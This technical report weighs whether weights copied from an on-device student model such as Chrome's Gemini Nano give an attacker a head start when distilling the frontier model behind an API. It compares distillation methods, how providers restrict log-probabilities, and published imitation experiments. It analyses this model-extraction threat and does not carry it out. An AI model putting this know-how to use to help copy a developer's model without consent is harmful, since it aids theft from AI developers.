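# Does an extracted on-device student model help an attacker distil the frontier model it came from?

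## What a shipped student is and how an attacker distils from an API

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its abilities come from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and the program uses to compute its output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and train it further. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface). A customer's program sends a prompt to the developer's server, which sends back an answer.

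The same companies put much smaller models on phones and laptops and in browsers. Many of these models come from distillation, which means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. A shipped student is a student whose weights its developer installs on users' devices.

An outsider can distil a model without the developer's consent by buying answers through the API and training another model on them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both complained publicly of such campaigns against Claude and GPT. The attacker needs a starting model to train, which could be an open-weight model that is free to download, such as Gemma, Llama or Qwen, or a shipped student copied from a device. The student may already have learned from the teacher the attacker wants to imitate, or from a close relative of it. This report is about whether that earlier training helps the attacker.

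A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. At each step, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the program picks one, appends it and repeats. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights on a very large body of text to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It supplies general capacities such as language use, broad reasoning and world knowledge, according to *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Training a ready-made model on a teacher's answers is one kind of fine-tuning.

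### A model on the user's own machine

Chrome is one example of how a small model reaches a device. The browser offers web developers built-in AI functions, such as a summariser, that run on Gemini Nano, a small relative of the Gemini models Google sells through its API. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), the first time a page calls one of these functions, Chrome runs a short graphics test to estimate the machine's speed. It then downloads a larger variant (around 4 billion weights) or a smaller one (around 2 billion), or falls back on the ordinary processor if the machine meets other requirements. A machine that meets none of the requirements gets no model. For some functions, including the proofreader, Chrome also downloads a small set of add-on weights that specialises the base model. Every update to the base model requires a complete new download.

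The model ends up as a file on the user's disk. Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) reported that users had found Gemini Nano stored as a multi-gigabyte file, which some took for spyware. Google told the site that it had offered the model in Chrome since 2024 and had begun rolling out a setting to remove it in February.

A developer has to assume that a determined device owner can read the weights of a model like this, because the model runs on the owner's hardware and the processor needs the weights in usable form. Encrypting the file makes reading them harder, but the device must then also hold whatever it needs to decrypt the file. The developer also can't recall copies. Chrome can delete or replace the file it manages, but not a duplicate that someone has already made.

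The copy contains the student's weights and the tokenizer, which the device needs to split text into tokens, but not the teacher, the training data or the teacher's answers. Developers often quantise on-device models, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the file fits. Four billion weights take 8 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 2 gigabytes at 4 bits. Someone who copies a quantised file gets the rounded weights and would have to train from those.

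### Three forms of distillation

The forms differ in where the training text comes from and in how much information the teacher gives about each token. A single next-token choice shows the difference. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) gives an example in which a Gemini model labels a lukewarm remark about a restaurant as positive, negative or neutral. The model returns log-probabilities (the natural logarithms of the probabilities) of −0.0214 for "Neutral", −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative", or about 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%. The table below treats each label as one token, rescales the three probabilities to sum to one, and compares them with those of an invented student that has not yet learned the task.

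| Next token | Teacher | Student before training |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.9883 | 0.50 |
| Positive | 0.0081 | 0.25 |
| Negative | 0.0036 | 0.25 |

**Hard-label distillation** uses only the text the teacher writes. The teacher answers a prompt $x$ with a sequence of tokens $y$, and training makes the student more likely to produce that sequence. Writing $\pi_\theta$ for the student's probabilities and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, the loss is

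$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad y \text{ written by the teacher.}$$

In the example the teacher almost always writes "Neutral", so the student's loss is −ln 0.50, or 0.69, and training raises its probability for "Neutral". Nothing in that loss indicates that "Positive" was the teacher's second most likely label.

**Soft-label distillation** uses the teacher's whole distribution. With $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $V$ for the vocabulary, Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the loss at position $t$ as a sum over every token $v$ that could come next:

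$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_{v \in V} q(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The sum equals $H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. The entropy $H(q)$ measures the teacher's uncertainty and does not depend on the student. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's and is zero when they match. In the example, the entropy is 0.07 and the divergence is 0.63, for a total of 0.70. This is close to the hard-label loss of 0.69, but it trains the student to match all three of the teacher's probabilities, including those that make "Positive" a little over twice as likely as "Negative".

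An outsider could in principle recover the same information from text. Thinking Machines note that sampled answers give an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, but an accurate estimate takes many samples. A thousand samples of this one label would contain, on average, about eight of "Positive" and four of "Negative", while a single soft label gives both probabilities directly.

**On-policy distillation** changes who writes. The student answers the prompt, and the teacher scores each token of the student's text. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, use a common version of the loss, which (leaving out their averaging over a batch) is

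$$L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

This is called the "reverse" divergence because the two distributions have swapped places. It penalises the student for putting probability where the teacher puts little. In the example it is about 1.6, because the student puts half its probability on "Positive" and "Negative" combined. Thinking Machines use an estimate that takes less compute: the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, calculated only for the token the student generated. This is about −3.4 for "Positive", which training then makes less likely, and about +0.7 for "Neutral", which training makes more likely.

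On-policy distillation is useful because a student trained only on a teacher's finished text is never trained on its own mistakes. After an early mistake that the teacher would not have made, the student has to continue a text unlike anything in its training. Song and Zheng cite an older result on imitation learning, which shows that a small error rate $\epsilon$ per step can, in the worst case, grow into a total loss of order $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps. Thinking Machines compare ordinary distillation to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose positions a novice rarely reaches, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade every move in one's own games.

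On-policy distillation can need far fewer prompts than plain fine-tuning. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model, on 400,000 prompts with answers from a larger model, which brought it to 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. Extrapolating from a trend, they estimated that plain fine-tuning would have needed about 2 million prompts in all to reach 70%, but they did not test this.

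On-policy distillation depends on its starting model more than other forms do, because the teacher scores only what the student writes. A good continuation that the student almost never produces therefore gets almost no reinforcement. Song and Zheng make this point about losses that score only the sampled token, and Thinking Machines fine-tunes the student on teacher text first for this reason. A starting model that already writes somewhat like the teacher would have less of this problem, if the attacker could run on-policy distillation at all.

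### What an API leaves to the outsider

A developer can use all three forms on its own teacher because it has the weights and can compute any output probability. Its student usually shares the teacher's tokenizer too, so their output distributions cover the same tokens. An outsider gets only what the API returns, which for current frontier models is mostly text.

| Form | What it needs from the teacher | Developer | Outsider with text only |
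|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-label | Written answers | Yes | Yes |
| Soft-label | Probabilities over the next token | Yes | No |
| On-policy | A score for each token the student wrote | Yes | Only a substitute |

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) says that APIs once widely returned log-probabilities and that many providers have since restricted them because of the extraction risk. The providers' documentation mostly supports this. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", which GPT-6 Astra does not accept. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models extends the restriction to the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI also withholds the raw text of that model's reasoning. The smaller GPT-6 Luna does accept "none", so the restriction is tighter on the larger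 models, which an attacker has more reason to copy.

Anthropic runs a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer always returns the log-probabilities field empty. Claude's native interface can return a summary of the model's reasoning.

Google's position is less clear. In July 2025 Dong announced that Gemini on Google's Vertex AI cloud service would report up to 20 alternatives for each token. Users have since complained on Google's developer forum that newer models do not. One thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reproduces an error message to that effect for previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. In another, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer reports getting no log probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6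 Flash, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still supplied them. These are customers' reports, not a policy statement from Google.

Even the 2025 feature would not have been enough for on-policy distillation, which needs the teacher's probabilities for text that someone else's model wrote. The feature returned probabilities for text that Gemini wrote. Its 20 alternatives were also a small part of the vocabulary, though Tang and colleagues describe versions of distillation that keep only the teacher's top few tokens at each position.

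An outsider's standard method is therefore hard-label distillation, which means fine-tuning the student on text the teacher wrote. *SODA* (2026) describes this as the usual approach, and describes access to GPT-5 and Claude as text-only in practice.

Researchers have built substitutes for the missing scores. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, train a second model, a discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The student writes its own answers, and the discriminator's score serves as its reward. With $D$ for the discriminator's score, $G(x)$ for the student's answer, $y$ for the teacher's and $\sigma$ for the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the two models pull in opposite directions on

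$$\max_G \min_D \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma\big(D(y) - D(G(x))\big)\big].$$

The method needs only text. It raised a 14-billion-weight Qwen model's chat-quality score, as graded by GPT-4o, from 50.0 to 52.1. Plain hard-label training reached 50.6, and the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7. The discriminator begins as a copy of the student, so the choice of starting model affects both. The method did worse when the researchers skipped a first round of plain fine-tuning. They attribute this to the discriminator telling the student's answers from the teacher's too easily.

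A shipped student might share its teacher's tokenizer, but the shared tokenizer loses much of its value to an attacker when the API returns only text. Chi and colleagues point out that mismatched tokenizers make it hard to compare probabilities. With only text, the attacker has no probabilities to compare and can retokenize the text with any tokenizer.

### The comparison that would answer the question

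The way to test whether a shipped student helps an attacker is to train two models of about the same size on the same set of answers from one teacher, using the same method and amount of computation. One model starts from the shipped student and the other from the best open-weight model of that size. Any difference between the results, beyond the noise of training, comes from the starting model.

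The query budget is the number of teacher answers the attacker can obtain. The attacker's money and the provider's quotas and monitoring limit it. Libon and colleagues separate it from the data budget, the number of distinct prompts the attacker has, because someone with few good prompts can still ask each one several times. They do not count the attacker's own computing, which suits their purpose of judging defences. A fair test of whether the student helps should hold computing fixed along with both budgets, because the effect of longer training could otherwise be mistaken for the effect of a better starting model.

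This comparison isolates one cause. It is not a prediction of what a sensible attacker would do, because open-weight models also come in much larger sizes than shipped students.

Starting from a shipped student could help an attacker in three ways. The attacker's model could reach a higher final score on some test of ability, reach the same score with fewer queries, or imitate the teacher more closely. In the second case, the student's head start is how many fewer teacher examples the attacker needs.

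A shipped student could help an attacker reach a higher score with the same number of queries, or the same score with fewer. In Thinking Machines' mathematics experiment, the score rose with the logarithm of the number of prompts, and the company extrapolated that going from 60% to 70% would take five times as many. At that rate, one extra percentage point takes about 17% more prompts, which is roughly 70,000 at the 60% mark and 300,000 just short of 70%. A modest lead in score could therefore save many queries. But if the open-weight model catches up with the shipped student once it has enough examples, the student saves the attacker queries without raising the final score, and an attacker with a generous budget would have little use for it.

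How closely a student imitates its teacher is separate from how capable it is. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this closeness fidelity. A high-fidelity copy repeats the teacher's mistakes, so it can be a worse model than a copy that imitates less closely. The distinction goes back at least to work by Jagielski and colleagues in 2020, which *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) summarises as the difference between matching a teacher on natural inputs and matching it even on adversarial ones. In a mild example from Chi and colleagues, the student trained by plain hard-label distillation shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than the student trained against a discriminator did, yet scored lower. Closer imitation helps someone who wants a frontier model's abilities only so far as it raises the student's score.

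No published experiment appears to make this comparison directly, though several come close. The literature on distillation is large, so a direct comparison may exist.

The experiment nearest in design is by Chi and colleagues, who trained Qwen and Llama models on GPT-5-Chat's answers to the same 200,000 prompts, for the same number of passes. This kept the teacher and the query budget fixed while the starting model changed. With plain hard-label training, the 3-billion-weight Qwen model went from 45.8 to 47.5 on their main test, and the Llama model of the same size went from 44.0 to 47.6. Among the larger models, Qwen (7 billion) went from 48.7 to 49.2 and Llama (8 billion) from 46.9 to 49.7. In both pairs, the model that started behind finished level or slightly ahead. The gaps are small and another model did the grading, but the result suggests that a starting model's score before distillation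 may be a poor guide to its score afterwards. None of these models was derived from GPT-5-Chat, so the experiment did not test the equivalent of a shipped student.

*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) has the opposite gap, because each student learns only from a teacher of its own family. It distils a 3-billion-weight Qwen model into a 0.5-billion-weight one, and a 3-billion-weight Llama model into a 1-billion-weight one, then compares each student with the same model before distillation. Training the small Llama on the Qwen teacher's answers, and the small Qwen on the Llama teacher's, would have filled the gap.

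Tang and colleagues vary what the teacher and student have in common, including their initial weights, pretraining data and architecture. They measure whether a preference, such as one for a particular animal, passes from teacher to student. A student can acquire a preference for bears without improving at mathematics.

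## The case that a shipped student gives a head start

There are no direct experiments, so the case for a head start relies on research into related problems. The developer may have trained the student on signals that the API does not provide, in which case the copied weights contain knowledge that an attacker would otherwise need queries to obtain. The student's answers are also already somewhat like the teacher's, which leaves less to correct, and it may use the same tokenizer.

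Researchers have argued for parts of this case, but nobody appears to have published the whole argument for a student copied from a device. Several papers find that a student learns more per example from a teacher's probabilities than from hard labels. In *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021) argue that an attacker gains a great deal by starting from weights pretrained on the same data as the victim's. Applying these results to a phone model is this report's reconstruction, as is everything below about tokenizers.

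### Signals that the API does not sell

A student model trained on soft labels retains in its weights some of the information in the teacher's probabilities. An attacker with only the teacher's text would have to estimate that information from many sampled answers.

Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, work out how much the extra information is worth in a simple setting. A teacher assigns one of $A$ labels to each of $S$ possible inputs, choosing at random according to its own probabilities, and a student sees $n$ examples. The error is the total variation distance between the two models (half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities), averaged over inputs. In the worst case, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the best possible student's error falls at these rates:

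| What comes with each input | Error |
|---|---|
| The teacher's label | $\sqrt{SA/n}$ |
| The label and its probability | $SA/n$ |
| The probabilities of all labels | $S/n$ |

Halving the error takes four times as many examples with hard labels but only twice as many with soft labels. With soft labels, the error also doesn't depend on the number of possible labels, which matters for a language model whose vocabulary may exceed 100,000 tokens.

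These rates overstate the advantage for real models. They describe a student that learns about each input separately, whereas a language model generalises from one context to another. Zhao and Zhu also show that hard labels can nearly match the $1/n$ rate when the teacher puts almost all its probability on one label. Gemini's 98% for "Neutral" in the restaurant example is close to this case, and many tokens in ordinary text are at least as predictable. Soft labels should help most where the teacher spreads its probability over several labels.

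In a classic experiment, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) trained a speech recogniser on about 20 million examples, 3% of a dataset. The network classified 44.5% of test frames correctly when trained on hard labels and 57.0% when trained on a teacher's soft labels. The same network reached 58.9% when trained on all the data. However, the hard labels came with the dataset, and the teacher had learned from the full dataset, so the gap between hard and soft labels partly reflects what the teacher learned from the other 97%.

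*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect. In its experiments on standard image sets, replacing the teacher's soft labels with hard ones removed much of the benefit of distillation. The student also needed the teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes, and the benefit was largest when data was scarce.

*Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) reports the result most favourable to the head-start view. The teachers in its experiments had memorised data with no general pattern to learn. Students trained on a teacher's soft labels for some of that data learned non-trivial information about the rest, which they had never seen. A shipped student could likewise contain knowledge of its teacher that nobody deliberately put there and that an attacker would not know to ask for.

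Most of this evidence comes from classifiers. For language models, *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) also treats the full distribution as a richer signal than text. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026), however, found that a blend of hard and soft labels did better than either alone. This could help the attacker, who would be adding hard labels to a student that had already learned from soft ones. But the attacker would apply them one after the other rather than blending them, and the later training could overwrite some of what the student learned earlier.

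It is also unclear which shipped students learned from soft labels. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that frontier labs routinely distil their own models into smaller ones for customers, but does not describe the training signals they use. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports that Apple distilled its 2026 on-device models from unspecified Gemini models, but does not disclose the training methods. If a developer trained its student only on the teacher's text, the student would contain nothing that an outsider could not in principle buy, although copying it would still save an attacker money.

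The student's teacher may also be out of date. Anthropic released a new Claude model while the Chinese lab MiniMax was running a distillation campaign against the previous one, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. A student distilled from the older model would have helped MiniMax distil the newer one only to the extent that the two models gave similar answers.

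### Less to correct

In the restaurant example, an untrained student gave "Neutral" a probability of 0.50, for a hard-label loss of 0.69. If a shipped student already gives it 0.90, the loss is 0.11. Each example adjusts the score behind a token in proportion to one minus the token's probability. That factor falls from 0.50 to 0.10 because the shipped student has already made most of the correction. The shipped student may also have learned the answer length, formatting and usual way of setting out a solution, which another starting model would have to learn from the attacker's first few thousand examples.

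The discriminator method in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* did worse without a first round of fine-tuning. A shipped student that already writes like its teacher might need less of that round, or none, though no one seems to have tried it.

Zhang and colleagues provide the closest experimental support. They used 10,000 queries to attack an image classifier that scored 78.4% on its task. The attacker's network reached 78.1% when it started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, but only 20.1% when it started from random weights. Zhang and colleagues conclude that when attacker and victim start from models pretrained on the same data, the pretrained weights give the attacker significant prior knowledge of the victim. An attacker without them needs many more queries. Against a different victim that scored 84.5%, a network with random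 starting weights reached 77.8% after a million queries.

The 58-point gap shows that starting weights can matter a lot. But it is weak evidence of a shipped student's advantage over Gemma or Qwen, because the network that did worse in this experiment started untrained, while those models have been extensively pretrained. The victim model also returned its probabilities, which frontier APIs mostly do not.

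There is also reason to doubt that a model that starts closer to the frontier model will finish closer. In *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 30 open models of 100 million to 7 billion weights on three tasks, using 200 to 1.6 million examples. The correlation between a model's performance before fine-tuning and its performance after training on the full dataset was 0.07 for translation, −0.11 for following instructions and −0.49 for summarisation. In one comparison, a 124-million-weight model did worse than a 256-million-weight model on small datasets but beat it on larger ones. None of these tasks involved imitating a particular teacher, so a shipped student's early lead might last longer, but an attacker could not assume that it would.

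A student's resemblance to its teacher also helps an attacker most on the tasks the attacker cares about. Anthropic found that the three campaigns it identified concentrated on agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. A small model built to summarise pages and correct spelling probably resembles its teacher most on short, everyday requests, where an attacker has the least to gain.

### A shared tokenizer

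A shared tokenizer gives little advantage while an API returns only text. It becomes useful if the API also returns probabilities, because each number then refers to a token in the student's own vocabulary. The attacker would then have the teacher's label and its probability, which is the middle row of Zhao and Zhu's table. The gain still depends on the training loss. Zhao and Zhu prove that the obvious loss, which weights each example by the teacher's probability, leads the student to exaggerate whatever the teacher already favours, and they had to design another loss to get the faster rate.

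The value of a shared tokenizer therefore depends on the provider's policy on token probabilities. OpenAI withholds them for GPT-6 Astra but appears to allow them for the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra when reasoning is off. Policies can also change abruptly. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, the customer wrote that the feature had worked for both preview models until that day. For an attacker who wants the strongest current models, the shared tokenizer is the weakest part of the case for a head start.

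### How the head start shrinks with budget

A simple formula makes the claim precise. It is illustrative: no one has fitted it to a shipped student, and the numbers below are invented. Let a model's error after training on $n$ teacher examples be

$$e(n) = e_\infty + a\,(n + n_0)^{-b}.$$

Here $e_\infty$ is the error that would remain after unlimited examples, $a$ sets the size of the error that training can remove, and $b$ sets how quickly training removes it. $n_0$ is the number of teacher examples equivalent to the model's earlier training. A shipped student with $n_0 = 100{,}000$ starts as though it had already seen 100,000 of the attacker's examples. If an open-weight model of the same size has $n_0 = 1{,}000$, the shipped student has a head start of 99,000 examples.

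Both use $a = 1$, $b = 0.25$ and $e_\infty = 0.40$. The last column adds a larger open-weight model with the same $n_0$ of 1,000. Its $e_\infty$ is lower, at 0.30, because a larger model can usually learn more from the same teacher.

| Teacher examples | Shipped student | Open model, same size | Larger open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.62% | 57.78% | 47.78% |
| 1,000 | 45.61% | 54.95% | 44.95% |
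| 52,000 | 45.06% | 46.59% | 36.59% |
| 150,000 | 44.47% | 45.07% | 35.07% |
| 16 million | 41.58% | 41.58% | 31.58% |

The shipped student leads the open model of the same size by about 9.3 points at 1,000 examples and 1.5 points at 52,000, the sizes of the training sets behind the low-cost models s1 and Alpaca. The lead is 0.6 points at 150,000 examples, roughly the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, and almost nothing at 16 million, the approximate total for all three campaigns. The open model always needs 99,000 more examples to catch up, which is a hundredfold increase from 1,000 but only a 0.6% increase from 16 million.

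The shipped student also gains almost nothing from its first 1,000 examples, because it has already made the easy improvements. An attacker with a tiny budget would benefit mainly from the developer's earlier work.

Published scaling laws, formulas for how error falls as training grows, support the general shape but not a fixed $n_0$. Lin and colleagues fit the loss after fine-tuning on $D$ examples as $B/(D_l + D^\beta) + E$, where $D_l$ is a "pre-learned data size" that plays much the same role as $n_0$. Including $D_l$ cut the average fitting error from 0.036 to 0.007. But they add it to $D^\beta$ rather than to $D$, so if two models differ only in $D_l$ and $\beta$ is below 1, the number of examples saved grows with the budget.

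In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured how much extra Python code a model trained from scratch would need to match one pretrained on ordinary text. For a 40-million-weight model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining was equivalent to adding about a thousand times that much code. While data was scarce, this benefit grew as the 0.18 power of the fine-tuning data, so ten times as much data increased it by only about half, and its share of the total shrank. When data was plentiful, the smallest models performed worse with pretraining than without it. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification and suggest that pretraining had made the weights hard to adapt. They did not establish whether larger models or better-tuned training would avoid it.

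*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits a law that is more favourable to the head-start view, because more pretraining reduces the multiplier on the error that fine-tuning removes. Suppose a shipped student's multiplier were 10% smaller than the open model's, with $b$ still 0.25. The open model would then need about 1.5 times as many examples to match the student, however many the student used. If the student used 16 million, the open model would need 24 million. But the difference in error at 16 million examples would be under 0.2 points. Under this law, a shipped student could save a large-scale attacker many queries without making the final model noticeably better.

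All of these comparisons use the same $e_\infty$, the error that remains after unlimited examples, for both models. If a developer's soft labels had lowered that error for the shipped student, its lead would never close completely. That would be the strongest support for the head-start view, but none of these experiments measures this effect for a shipped student.

The larger open model starts about 2 points behind the shipped student, overtakes it after roughly 700 examples, and leads by more than 8 points at 52,000. The case for a head start is therefore strongest when the attacker has few teacher examples and needs a model no larger than the shipped student.

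Even then, its strength depends on $n_0$, and no one appears to have published a measurement of $n_0$ for a shipped student. If $n_0$ were 10,000, the lead over the open model of the same size would fall to 5.2 points at 1,000 examples and 0.3 at 52,000. If it were a million, the leads would be 11.8 and 3.5 points. The comparison with the larger model depends much less on $n_0$. Even an unlimited $n_0$ could only bring the shipped student's error down to 40%, which the larger model reaches after 9,000 examples.

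## The case that open small models serve as well

The opposing view is that an attacker has little use for a shipped student, because they can already train a free model on a proprietary API's outputs quickly and cheaply. On this view, the student's head start saves some teacher examples, but those examples may cost little, and a copied student has drawbacks that a downloaded model doesn't. The evidence comes mostly from projects that have distilled proprietary models into open ones since 2023. None of these projects compared its results with those from a shipped student, so they show what an attacker can achieve without one, but not how much more a student would have helped.

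### Cheap imitation and its limits

The best-known early example is Alpaca, which a Stanford group released in March 2023 (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). The group fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-weight model from Meta, on 52,000 instructions with answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They started from 175 human-written examples and prompted the OpenAI model to produce more like them. The data cost less than $500. Training took three hours on eight A100 processors and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Alpaca's answer in 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003's in 89.

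At those prices, a head start of 52,000 examples would have been worth under $500. Long reasoning answers from a current frontier model would cost more, but the sum helps explain why proponents of the open-model view consider a head start a minor saving.

The evaluation was weak, however. The people who built the model also judged it, and the test consisted of single requests for things like emails and social media posts. Taori and colleagues also noticed that Alpaca invented facts more often than its teacher did. For instance, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which was the capital only until 1974.

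In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether results like Alpaca's were as good as they seemed. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated around 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

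However, on every benchmark the researchers used, covering exam questions, programming and factual recall, the models trained on broad conversations did the same or worse than before training. Adding more conversations barely changed the ratings or the benchmark scores, while starting from a larger model raised both.

Imitation worked much better when the researchers targeted a narrower task. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, and trained on those instead. ChatGPT scored 31 on Natural Questions.

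| Starting model | Before training | After broad conversations | After 6,000 factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The targeted data closed 36% of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and 64% for the larger one. So an attacker who wants one skill is in a much better position than one who wants a general copy, and benefits more from a better starting model.

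The crowd workers were responding to style. Before training, LLaMA wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so in 81%, close to the 83% that Gudibande and colleagues found when they compared ChatGPT with a second ChatGPT answer. Much of this change came early in training. After 20 million tokens, less than a seventh of the full set, the correlation between the two models' answer lengths had risen from −0.11 to 0.51, compared with 0.67 for the second ChatGPT answer.

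This weakens one part of the argument that a student model gives an attacker a head start. A shipped student may already have its teacher's formatting, answer length and tone, but these seem to be the traits an open model learns fastest, and learning them did not improve its benchmark scores.

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly trains it to use knowledge it already has. They think the way to improve an open model is to build a better base, and they used model size as a proxy for base quality. Their conclusion favours open models only if the open model is a stronger base than the shipped one, which depends on how the two compare at the same size.

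The experiment also tested only distillation on a modest amount of teacher text after pretraining. A developer can also distil its student during pretraining, on far more text and with soft labels. These results therefore count against the value of a student that has only learned to sound like its teacher, but one that has learned more deeply could still be valuable.

### A thousand examples and a strong base

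Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) got a large gain in mathematics nearly two years after Alpaca, with far fewer examples. In *s1*, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions, each with an answer and a reasoning trace (the written steps before the answer) from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking API. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors.

They also added a trick that needs no training. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the program blocks the marker that ends the trace and inserts the word "Wait", which sometimes leads the model to catch a mistake. In the table, MATH500 and AIME 2024 are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1-preview was a leading proprietary reasoning model a few months earlier.

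| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, after fine-tuning | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, with "Wait" added | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (teacher) | 60.0 | not tested | not tested |

The student scored nearly as well as its teacher on AIME but gained less on GPQA, where it stayed well behind o1-preview. This roughly fits the findings of Gudibande and colleagues, since science questions depend more on knowledge than competition mathematics does.

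The choice of examples greatly affected the score. Muennighoff and colleagues began with 59,029 questions and removed those with errors or bad formatting, then those that either of two Qwen models could already solve. From the remaining 24,496, they sampled 1,000 across subjects, favouring questions with long traces. Training on this set gave an AIME score of 50.0. When they instead picked 1,000 questions at random, the score was 36.7. When they spread the questions evenly over subjects and ignored difficulty, it was 26.7, the same as the untrained model's. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3 but took 394 processor-hours, compared with 7 for the selected 1,000. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 50.0 and 53.3 is one problem.

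The figure of 1,000 examples understates the number of queries needed. The researchers got traces from Gemini for all 59,000 questions before they chose the best, partly by trace length. An attacker who copied the method would need about 59,000 answers, unless they had another way to choose the questions. Even so, that is about 0.4% of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the three campaigns against Claude.

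Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesise that so few examples sufficed because Qwen's pretraining data, which ran to trillions of tokens, contained large amounts of reasoning, and fine-tuning only activated an ability the model already had. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) restates the result more strongly and concludes that the ability must already be latent in the pretrained weights. The training data offers some support for this explanation. A grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 answers correct, so the model can't have gained mainly by learning right answers. It seems to have learned to work at length and check its work.

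This would also explain why s1 succeeded where the broad imitation of ChatGPT failed. The starting model was stronger, the training text contained reasoning as well as answers, and the target was narrow. But no one varied these three factors separately, and Muennighoff and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on a weak base model.

The teacher still made a difference. A week later the group regenerated the traces for the same 1,000 questions with DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and trained the same starting model on them. Without the "Wait" trick, the new student scored 50.0 on AIME 2025, compared with 26.7 for the original. Traces from Claude 3.7 gave worse results than R1's.

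The best argument for the open-model view is that if an open base already has most of the ability, a shipped student can save the attacker no more than the examples needed to bring it out. But this argument depends on a sufficiently strong base, and s1 started from a model with 32 billion weights (64 gigabytes at 16 bits each), many times more than either variant of Gemini Nano. The result shows what an attacker can do when free to choose a large open model. It is much weaker evidence about an open model with 4 billion weights, which may have less latent ability to bring out.

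### The approach in 2026

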